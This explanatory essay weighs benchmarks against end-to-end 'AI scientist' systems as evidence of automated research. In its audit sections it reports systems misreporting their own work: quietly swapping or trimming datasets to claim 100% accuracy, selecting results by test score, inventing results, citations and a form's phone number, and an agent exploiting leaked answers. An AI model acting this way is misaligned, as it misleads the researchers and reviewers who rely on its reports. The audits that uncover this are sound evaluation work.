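# Are end-to-end "AI scientist" systems better evidence of research automation than benchmarks?

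## What does an "AI scientist" system do that a benchmark does not test?

An "AI scientist" is an AI system built to carry out scientific research with little human help. The label comes from The AI Scientist, a program that the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers released in August 2024. It picks an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. A system that covers all these stages is called end-to-end. A more common way to measure what AI can do is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets anyone compare a new system with older ones. People now cite both as evidence of research automation, which means AI doing the work of research, from choosing questions to drawing conclusions.

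The evidence matters because forecasts of very fast AI progress assume a loop in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that in the later phase of that model, AI speeds up research through superhuman "research taste", or judgment about what is worth trying. Some employees of AI companies think the loop is near. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. One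 of the letter's premises is that these companies have almost fully automated their research and development.

Observers disagree about what the growing use of AI in research means, according to a report by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, on its July 2025 workshop. Some take it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as more of the software tooling that researchers have always used. Better measurement might settle this disagreement, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that the existing data come mainly from benchmarks and may not reflect real-world automation.

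### Three benchmarks

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The entrant is an agent, a language model that acts in steps and uses tools such as a code interpreter. It receives the competition's description and data and, in the standard set-up, has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. A grading program then ranks those predictions on the original competition's leaderboard of human entrants and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules. Where more than a thousand teams took part, bronze goes to the top 10%. Tasks like these are called verifiable tasks because a program can score the result. The best agent in 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reported medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76.0%), from a single run with 48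 hours for each.

RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems, and its main attraction is the comparison with human experts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, so agents can be given the same time budget as people. It also notes that the human result for 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. A person who spent all 32 hours on one attempt could have built on the first day's findings.

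The third example, *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 90 published studies in computer science, medicine and social science. The agent must run a study's code and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a neural network at a certain point in training. Each study yields three tasks of increasing difficulty, 270 in all. At the easiest level, the agent already has the output and only has to find the answers in it. At the middle level, it has a file that sets up the right software. At the hardest, it has only a page of instructions and must install everything and work out the right command. It passes a task only if every answer is correct. The best agent in 2024 passed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, the benchmark's developers put the figure at 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with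 Claude Code)*.

A test has construct validity to the extent that its score measures the ability one cares about. Siegel and colleagues had this in mind when they chose real research code over toy problems for CORE-Bench, but the need for reliable scoring worked against it. They took their studies from CodeOcean, a site whose code is known to run with little effort, and kept only code that finished in under 45 minutes and needed a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias toward studies that were already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues themselves found that only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers with code and data in a 2022 reproducibility challenge were completely reproducible. A high score on CORE-Bench therefore shows that an agent can re-run reproducible studies, but is weaker evidence that it would recognize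 a study that can't be reproduced.

MLE-bench also has problems with its medal thresholds and with leaked answers. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition in which 150 teams share a perfect score, so an entry scoring 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal. Such thresholds can also reverse the order of two agents. In the same study, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%), although its average leaderboard position was 10.4 percentage points lower. The benchmark's code page, *MLE-Bench*, lists a competition about requests for free pizza in which one column of the data reveals the outcome. In early 2026, the top entry on that page's leaderboard had 77.8%, but its makers had noted that their agent exploited leaked answers. The best entry without such a note had 61.3%.

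Faults like these are fixable. It is harder to change the fact that, in all three benchmarks, someone else has already chosen the question, collected the materials and decided what counts as success.

### How The AI Scientist works

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which still needs a person to write a code template as its starting point. The template contains a small working experiment, such as training a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare, along with a plotting script and a blank paper layout. From the template and one or two sample ideas, a language model proposes new ideas, each with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system adds each idea to an archive, which it gives the model when generating the next one. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic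 papers, and discards any idea too close to published work.

For an idea that survives, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs the first experiment. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. It records the results in notes like those in a lab journal, uses them to revise the plan, and runs the next experiment, up to a limit of five. It then writes the paper section by section from the notes and plots, with up to 20 rounds of searching for references. Finally, the Automated Reviewer, a language model using a conference's reviewing guidelines, scores the paper. The whole process cost about $10 to $15 per paper in 2024.

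In April 2025, Yamada, Lange and colleagues dropped the template in *The AI Scientist-v2*, because someone had to write a new one for every topic. The second version starts from a broad topic, drafts something like the abstract of a grant proposal while consulting Semantic Scholar, and writes its own code from scratch. It organizes its experiments as a tree, because running them in a single line had often led to short-sighted work.

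Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. A language model writes the code and the system runs it. If the code crashes, the system marks the node "buggy". If the code runs, a second model that can read images inspects the plots, and the node is also marked buggy if that model finds a fault, such as a missing legend or a misleading picture. All other nodes count as "non-buggy", though a non-buggy experiment can still be the wrong one to run. The system then extends several nodes at once. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it; otherwise, it picks the most promising non-buggy node and tries to improve on it.

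An "experiment manager" takes this search through four stages:

1. A first prototype. The stage ends as soon as a basic version runs.
2. Tuning. The system adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training settles down and the code has run on at least two datasets.
3. The main experiments, which go on until the computing budget is spent. If they finish much faster than planned, the manager suggests more complex ones.
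4. Ablations, in which the system tests how much each component of the method matters, again until the budget is spent.

At the end of each stage, a language model compares the candidates and picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. The manager also repeats the chosen experiment several times so the paper can report an average and a spread. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of both versions, reports that a complete run takes from several hours to more than 15.

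Yamada and colleagues took the idea for the tree search from AIDE, an agent designed for Kaggle competitions and used to get the best score in the original MLE-bench study. AIDE chooses which node to extend by a number, such as accuracy on held-out data, which suits Kaggle tasks because improving that number is the goal. An open research question has no such number, so the AI Scientist has a language model judge the candidates from their metrics, how their training progressed and the quality of their plots. MLE-bench already tests much of what the system does: writing, running, fixing and improving machine-learning code. Beyond what the benchmark tests, the AI Scientist chooses a question, uses a model's judgment in place of a scoring rule, and explains what the results mean.

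Google's AI co-scientist (2025) proposes hypotheses that human scientists then test, so it is not an end-to-end system, though people often mention it alongside such systems.

### What each kind of evidence can show

End-to-end runs also test whether the stages work together. An agent might do well at each stage when it gets clean inputs and still fail when it has to work from its own earlier output. Lu and colleagues counted how many ideas got through each stage. In one set of runs, on diffusion models (which generate data such as images), GPT-4o produced 51 ideas, of which 41 passed the novelty check, 17 got through the experiments and 16 became papers. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the counts were 51, 49, 38 and 38. Both models are long out of date, but the counts show where ideas failed, which a single score would not. A test of coding alone would have missed a subtler failure in a paper that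 Lu and colleagues examined closely, where the text reported a "3.3% improvement" although an error measure had worsened from 0.090 to 0.093.

A benchmark can detect when a report doesn't match the work behind it. The end-to-end part of AstaBench, a suite of research tasks that Zhang and colleagues review, checks an agent's report, code and other outputs against a list of required steps. In 16% of those checks, the report seemed to meet a requirement but the code or outputs contradicted it. However, someone had to write the list beforehand, which is hard to do when nobody has chosen the research question yet.

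Benchmarks, for their part, count failures. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts drawn from them succeeds is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Chan and colleagues found that the average success rate of OpenAI's o1-preview over their 75 competitions rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. Showing the best of many papers is like reporting something close to the second figure, and the reader needs the first as well. In the trial of the second AI Scientist, one of three papers scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. Yamada and colleagues had picked three ideas from about forty, run each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. This is a reasonable way to find out the most a system can do, but it doesn't show what the system usually does.

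Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They overstate it because tasks defined precisely enough to score automatically can also be trained for, because test questions leak into training data, and because a sealed test environment leaves out the complications of real work. They understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA, or when the cost of running hundreds of tasks keeps the budget for each one small. An average over many tasks is also a poor guide to the best an agent can do.

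CORE-Bench illustrates both errors. *CORE-Bench is solved* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark developers' standard scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The same model scored 78% with a different scaffold, Claude Code, and correcting faults in the grading and dropping one impossible task raised the score to 95%. The first score badly understated the model's ability, but the last may overstate it, since the developers concede that the tasks may be easier than real reproduction.

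As a remedy, Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy, real tasks. People may help it past incidental obstacles, and they then study in detail what it did. Kapoor and colleagues tried this by having an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Apple still approved it. Approval by a gatekeeper is a coarse measure of quality, and there is no obvious reason why this would be true for apps but not for papers.

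The workshop trial of The AI Scientist fits this description in part. Real reviewers assessed a few of its outputs, and the system's developers read the papers and code closely, but nobody helped the system past obstacles during a run. The trial also shares the weaknesses that Kapoor and colleagues admit in their method. Others cannot repeat such a run exactly. Two runs of one agent may differ by more than two different agents do, so the results cannot rank models. Judging the output takes a lot of expert time, and human help makes it unclear whose achievement the result is. For these reasons they call open-world evaluations a complement to benchmarks, useful for showing what is possible and what automatic scoring misses, but not a replacement for the comparisons and rates that benchmarks provide. They want evaluators to report a success rate alongside the best case where possible. Yamada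 and colleagues had no such rate to report; they wrote that they were testing whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, and they left how often it could do so for later work.

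## How good are the papers when experts check them?

In 2025, Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers written by the second version of the AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. Workshops are side meetings for preliminary work, and this one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for negative results and practical failures in deep learning. The organizers had agreed to the trial, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

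One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written papers belong in such venues. Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organizers therefore never did the final check, at which they could still have rejected the paper. According to Yamada and colleagues, the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it.

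The paper describes a new way of training neural networks to handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. The idea failed, which suited the workshop's theme. The team also reviewed all three papers as if for ICLR's main conference and judged none of them good enough. One error it found was a citation that credited a well-known type of network from 1997 to a 2016 author. *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) quotes Jakob Macke, a machine-learning professor, as saying that some scientists don't count the workshop result as a peer-reviewed publication.

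The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. If three average papers each have a 70% chance and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1-0.3^3 = 0.973,$$

or about 97%. A much weaker system would often pass the same test. With a 30% chance per paper, it would still get at least one acceptance 66% of the time. One success in three tries is statistically compatible with almost any underlying rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%). The trial does establish that such a system can write a paper that reviewers find acceptable for a workshop.

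### Picking the three papers

Yamada and colleagues list how much output the three papers were picked from:

| Paper submitted | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7, 6 |
| Label-noise calibration | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

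People made choices at every stage. They first looked for ideas that fitted the workshop and that current language models could carry out. They then dropped experiments whose code failed or didn't test the stated hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing figures and excess length, but they did not edit the papers.

Yamada and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with many others, at a greater total cost. That is correct, and it answers the suspicion that humans wrote the papers. But the success rate per paper is still unknown. Most of the 161 ideas never reached an experiment. The three submissions came from 37 write-ups, and no outside reviewer scored the other 34. If all 34 would have failed, the rate is 1 in 37, or under 3%. If the team mostly discarded drafts with trivial formatting faults,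 the rate could be far higher.

The reply also leaves out the work of finding the one good paper in a batch, without which the batch isn't useful. Here people did much of that work, partly by checking whether the code matched the idea. Other projects have needed similar help. *Jr. AI Scientist*, a system that starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on its method, produced about ten ideas for each starting paper. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), human reviewers removed some of them, others failed to beat the original method, and one succeeded.

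### How much does one acceptance tell us?

Even without selection, a single acceptance would be weak evidence, because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, measured this disagreement by sending about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35%.

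Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance on a second review. At that rate, a new committee would have about a 38% chance (1 − 0.851³) of accepting at least one of three rejected papers. Good papers can also be rejected by chance, so the two rejections at the ICLR workshop are weak evidence too.

Peer review remains inconsistent even when selection is stricter. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the papers that the two committees had singled out for special presentation, 29 by one and 25 by the other, and found only three in common. Acceptance at a main conference is still better evidence than acceptance at a workshop, since the typical main-conference paper is better, but a single acceptance is a noisy signal.

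In 2025, ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system built by the company Intology. The paper is about getting language models to drop their safety rules over the course of a conversation. ACL (2025) reports 1,700 main-conference acceptances from more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20%. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, the final review score placed Zochi's paper in the top 8.2%.

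Zochi had human help, though. People gave it the general topic, made the figures, corrected formatting and small writing errors, and checked the results and code. They also wrote the replies to reviewers, which can affect acceptance. Intology says the system otherwise worked alone, but Yamada and colleagues, who build a rival system, describe Zochi as a collaboration in which people steered the experiments. They may partly be describing different versions, since Intology says the version that produced the ACL paper was more autonomous than earlier ones. Intology submitted only this paper because it thought it valuable enough to publish, so the number of failures is again unknown.

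*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, concludes that end-to-end systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major venues. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a system that recovers better from failed experiments, but reports that the system's papers still fall below a strict main-conference bar even when the experiments run and produce real measurements.

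### The Automated Reviewer

Three papers are too few to show whether the system's papers improve as language models improve. For that claim, Yamada and colleagues rely on the Automated Reviewer, which generates five separate reviews of a paper and combines them into one decision. They tested it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and found a balanced accuracy of 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. For a human comparison, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Scoring one committee's decisions against the other's gave 66%.

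The two averages are close, but the Automated Reviewer accepts 45% of the papers that humans rejected (its false-positive rate), while the second NeurIPS committee accepted only 17%. Suppose humans accepted 35 papers out of 100. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 29 of those 35 and about 29 of the 65 that humans rejected, so humans would have accepted only half of the papers it accepts. Its decisions would match theirs on about 65 papers, the same number as if it rejected everything. A human committee with the NeurIPS error rates would accept about 17 of the 35 and 11 of the 65. It would miss more good papers but accept far fewer bad ones, and accepting bad papers is the more worrying mistake when the question is whether an AI system's work is good enough.

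Yamada and colleagues point out that the comparison is loose because the human figures come from a different pool of papers. They also report that the Automated Reviewer has an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for humans. F1 measures how well a reviewer picks out the accepted papers. But random decisions on the ICLR papers score 0.47, almost as high as the human score.

The Automated Reviewer's leniency matters less for the trend than it might seem. It is easy to adjust. In one test, adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut the false-positive rate from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of accepted papers that the reviewer wrongly rejected from 15% to 41%. A trend also depends on whether better papers score higher than worse ones, wherever the acceptance threshold is set. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the Automated Reviewer scores the accepted one higher about 69%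 of the time, or 65% for papers from 2025, which could not have been in its training data. That is accurate enough to detect a difference between large groups of papers.

Each model's average rests on only three or six papers, all from three ideas. The rise across 11 models is statistically significant, so newer models probably do write papers that the Automated Reviewer scores higher. Experts might not see as much improvement. The reviewer was tested on conference submissions, and it assesses only the finished text, so better prose could raise the score without better research. In its favour, its default settings put all three workshop papers below the conference bar, which matches the team's own judgment.

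Language models used as judges can rank the same AI-written papers differently. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had three models score 75 such papers. Claude's and Gemini's rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.91), but GPT-5.4's correlation with either was only about 0.32. A trend measured with one model as the judge might look different with another.

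### Checking the code and logs

The earliest independent audit tested the first AI Scientist and is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, Beel and colleagues had the system run 12 research cycles on energy-efficient recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Papoyan reports in *AI Scientist in Practice* that five of the 12 (42%) crashed because of coding errors. The system also labelled familiar techniques as novel, and some papers contained placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". Sachs quotes the testers, who compared the system to an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". The papers cost $6 to $15 each.

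Papoyan, a student at the University of Siegen, repeated the exercise on a smaller scale. Three of eight experiments failed. Papoyan also checked five ideas and judged that all were already known, though the system had called four of them new. This judgment relied on general knowledge of the field, not a systematic search. Of these faults, crashes will probably disappear soonest, because language models have become much better at coding.

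Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that are harder to notice than a crash because the paper can still look normal. They tested the second AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented task in which the system had to work out the hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into two classes. Because the task was new, neither system could have learned the answer in training.

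In one experiment, 20% or 30% of the test labels were secretly flipped, so a legitimate method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97% in another. It got these scores by using only part of the dataset or making up a new one, not by looking at the test answers. The finished paper sometimes failed to mention that the data had changed.

Luo and colleagues also studied how the systems choose which result to report. Researchers normally keep test data for a final check, because picking the method with the best test score makes it look better than it is. Luo and colleagues ranked five candidate experiments by their training and validation scores, then reversed their test scores so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that candidate before the change, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards.

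Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of fault, using 200 cases for each kind, half with the fault and half without. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For data leakage, where test data gets into training, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

These figures come from a language model, and a human expert might do better with the paper alone. The researchers also planted the leakage cases themselves because neither system had produced any. Even with full access, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Still, probably no reader could detect a discarded run or a swapped dataset that the paper doesn't mention. Conference reviewers usually judge the paper and only sometimes see the code.

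### All 166 papers from one system

FARS, an end-to-end system from the company Analemma, comes closest to supplying the missing success rate. In its first public run, it worked from nine suggested topics and produced 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the total cost at about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. They released all of the papers, with the code and logs. FARS screened its own proposals, but no human picked the best results.

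Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They had access to the code, logs and raw output, and were told to check each paper's claims against them. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The mean rating was 3.17, and nobody gave an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or more reviews, two averaged 6.

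That last count is a little harsh because no rating exceeded 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it that score. A real conference might well accept a paper with scores of 6, 6 and 4. But the reviewing guidelines were generous in other ways. Reviewers were instructed not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-tested negative result as a full contribution.

Because FARS's whole output is on record, we can calculate how much it spent for each paper that averaged 6 in review. Among the 140 reviewed papers, 16 had that average, or one for about every $9,800 spent. Among papers with at least two reviews, two did, or one for about every $53,000. Neither figure includes the time of the experts whose reviews identified these papers.

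The reviewers raised integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%), including invented results, citations to papers that don't exist, and methods that the code did not implement. Criticism of the experiments was far more common, appearing in about 93% of reviews, often because the experiments covered too few datasets or settings. The reviewers scored presentation higher than soundness or contribution, so a reader who judged these papers by their presentation would overrate them.

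Analemma recruited the reviewers itself. Most were PhD students, and they chose which papers to review. In 74.5% of the reviews, they reported using a language model, mainly to polish or summarize. It isn't clear which way this biases the ratings. Volunteers may favor AI research, but people asked to look for fabrication may be stricter than usual. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the exercise as an independent conference review.

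An automated reviewer from Stanford gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, while the human average per paper was 3.23. The same program gave papers from the first AI Scientist an average of 2.29 and those from the second 2.40, though the second figure comes from only three papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal likewise found that all three of their language models rated FARS above both versions of The AI Scientist, which fits the claim that newer systems write better papers. But their comparison gave FARS an advantage, because it used FARS's own research proposals and, for each one, a single paper that a language model had merged from three AI Scientist papers. Even with that advantage, FARS averaged only 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5.

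## Are the systems' discoveries new, and do they hold up?

A machine-learning reviewer can read a system's paper, code and logs, and a biologist can also test the system's idea in a laboratory. The best-known system to be tested this way is Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues), published in Nature in May 2026, is the fullest account.

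### A tournament of hypotheses

A scientist enters a research goal and any constraints, such as the available experimental techniques. A supervisor program then divides the work among six kinds of agent, all built on Google's Gemini models. The Generation agent searches the literature and produces hypotheses, partly by simulating a scientific debate. The Reflection agent criticizes them using web search, without which the system tended to let through ideas that seemed new but were implausible. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, the Proximity agent identifies closely related ones, and the Evolution agent combines or reworks the best. A Meta-review agent looks for patterns in which hypotheses win or lose these comparisons and passes them on to the other agents, and the cycle repeats. The scientist can add comments or new ideas at any point.

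The ranking uses the Elo system from chess, in which every competitor has a rating. If hypothesis A has rating $R_A$ and hypothesis B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected win rate against B is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A 200-point lead gives $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 76%. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. At that lead, the favorite gains 24% of the maximum stake if it wins and gives up 76% if it loses.

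The ratings depend on a Gemini model's judgment of which hypothesis is better, unlike chess ratings, which depend on the results of games. Gemini models also wrote the hypotheses. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that came later in a run had higher ratings. On 15 difficult goals set by seven biomedical researchers, the system's hypotheses were eventually rated higher than the researchers' own "best guess" answers. But both results could also appear if the system were only getting better at writing what the judge prefers, such as longer or more detailed proposals. To check the ratings, Google Research used GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. That is some reassurance, but open research goals have no answer key to check the ratings against.

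Human experts gave weaker support. For 11 of the 15 goals, the researchers who had set them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which was which. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give every system an average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals, so a lead this small could easily be chance. The experts also gave the co-scientist the highest marks for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say they would need larger studies to draw reliable conclusions.

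### Leukaemia drugs

The first laboratory test was a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Google's team gave the system a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 cancer types. Oncologists then reviewed 30 of its top-ranked candidates for leukaemia and picked five to test, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse.

Three of the five drugs inhibited leukaemia cells. The most striking was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which worked in most of the cell lines at very low concentrations. However, doctors had already tried it on leukaemia patients in a phase II trial, with limited success. The co-scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet had other treatment, but a test on cells can't show whether that would help.

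The team then set a stricter task, asking the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and giving it no expert feedback or extra data. Experts again chose which drugs to test from the system's list. One of their three choices worked: KIRA6, a compound that blocks the protein IRE1α. The table shows the concentration at which KIRA6 had half its maximum effect on each type of cell, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell.

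| Cell line | Type | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-cancerous | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold gap in sensitivity between KG-1a and the non-cancerous cells, which suggests that a dose could kill the KG-1a cells and spare the non-cancerous ones. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than the non-cancerous cells, needing about five and ten times the concentration, respectively.

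The system gave a fair assessment of this idea's novelty, rating it moderate because other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6. The first AI Scientist, by contrast, labelled familiar techniques as novel.

It is hard to say whether three hits out of five, or one out of three, is good, because the tests had no comparison group, such as drugs that oncologists picked without the system. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish. The system also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in KG-1a cells some interfered with each other.

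Soon after the 2025 announcement, the pathologist Favia Dubyk said the leukaemia results were too vague for a legitimate scientist to take seriously, according to Futurism. The Nature paper includes detailed dose measurements, which address part of that complaint. It also describes the cell tests as a viability check that cannot replace animal studies and clinical trials.

### Liver fibrosis

The second case includes a comparison with a human expert, although a very small one. Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that has few treatments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence, contribute to the disease. Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor who led the work with Guan, told Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological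 mystery*, that the team used a single, carefully prepared prompt. It specified the focus on epigenomic changes and the laboratory's method, which uses organoids, tiny liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells.

People had therefore chosen the disease, the kind of target and the test. The co-scientist proposed three targets (HDAC enzymes and the proteins DNMT1 and BRD4) and recommended ways to measure the drugs' effects. For comparison, Peltz picked two other targets from the literature.

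Drugs against two of the co-scientist's targets, HDACs and BRD4, reduced scarring without poisoning the organoids. A drug against another of its targets, DNMT1, was toxic and did not reduce scarring. The drugs against Peltz's two targets did not work. The HDAC drug, vorinostat, is already approved for cancer, which would make it easier to try in patients.

Two out of three against none out of two looks like a win for the machine, but five targets are very few. Suppose that two of the five work and that somebody picks three at random. The chance of picking both working ones is

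$$\binom{3}{2}\Big/\binom{5}{2}=\frac{3}{10}.$$

Luck alone would produce a result this good 30% of the time. The organoids also had no immune cells, which matter in liver disease. The researchers added each drug together with the chemical that triggers scarring, so they showed only that the drugs can prevent scars, and many patients already have scars. Peltz told Dolan that the laboratory was now testing vorinostat on established fibrosis.

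"There is nothing new here," Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said of the suggestions, in remarks to New Scientist quoted by Futurism. He added that the drugs were all well established as treatments for scarring. O'Reilly has a strong case on BRD4. A 2017 review, *BRD4 inhibition for the treatment of pathological organ fibrosis*, describes experiments in which JQ1, a drug that Guan and colleagues later tested, stopped the liver's scar-forming cells from multiplying and maturing. A 2024 review, *BRD4*, reports that JQ1 prevented and reversed liver fibrosis in mice.

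The idea of treating liver fibrosis with vorinostat was obscure but not new. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the drug reduced fibrosis in rodents. "Well established" is too strong, though. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in PubMed, a database of medical research, and only seven mentioned vorinostat. Two of those had tested it directly. The co-scientist's contribution was to pick the drug out of this literature. That is useful if the system does it reliably, but five targets are too few to tell whether it does.

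### How bacterial elements spread

The third case, which people cite most often as a discovery, involves phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head packed with DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. It can usually infect only one species or a few strains. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can make their own heads but not tails. Because cf-PICIs depend on phages to spread, researchers were puzzled to find identical ones in different species.

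José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had solved the puzzle but not yet published the answer. The cf-PICI heads take tails from phages that infect different species, and the borrowed tail determines which bacterium they can enter. When Google offered a trial of its AI co-scientist, Penadés gave it a question the team had already explored, according to the university's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Two days later, the system had produced five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs spread by interacting with the tails of diverse phages.

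This hypothesis holds up better than anything in the other two cases, because the team had already confirmed it by experiment. Its novelty is more doubtful. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the team's research question, introduction and list of references. One paper it received, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues' *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), came from Penadés's own group and had already shown that cf-PICIs hijack phage tails. The remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from phages of other species. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist, though he credited the system with putting them together.

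The people who framed the question already knew the answer, and an introduction and reference list written with hindsight are likely to include the information needed to reach it and leave out many false leads. Someone facing the puzzle for the first time would have to work out which papers mattered. It is also unfair to compare the system's two days with the team's years of work, because the team had to run the experiments that showed the idea was true.

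Even so, much good research combines findings that nobody had put together, and experts can miss a connection for years. Penadés's group knew its own 2023 paper better than anyone and still found the answer surprising. The team also tried the question on other leading language models, and according to Dolan, none of them produced the right hypothesis. If the prompt had given the answer away, they probably would have. This was only one question, and newer models might do better, but the comparison is good evidence that the step was not trivial.

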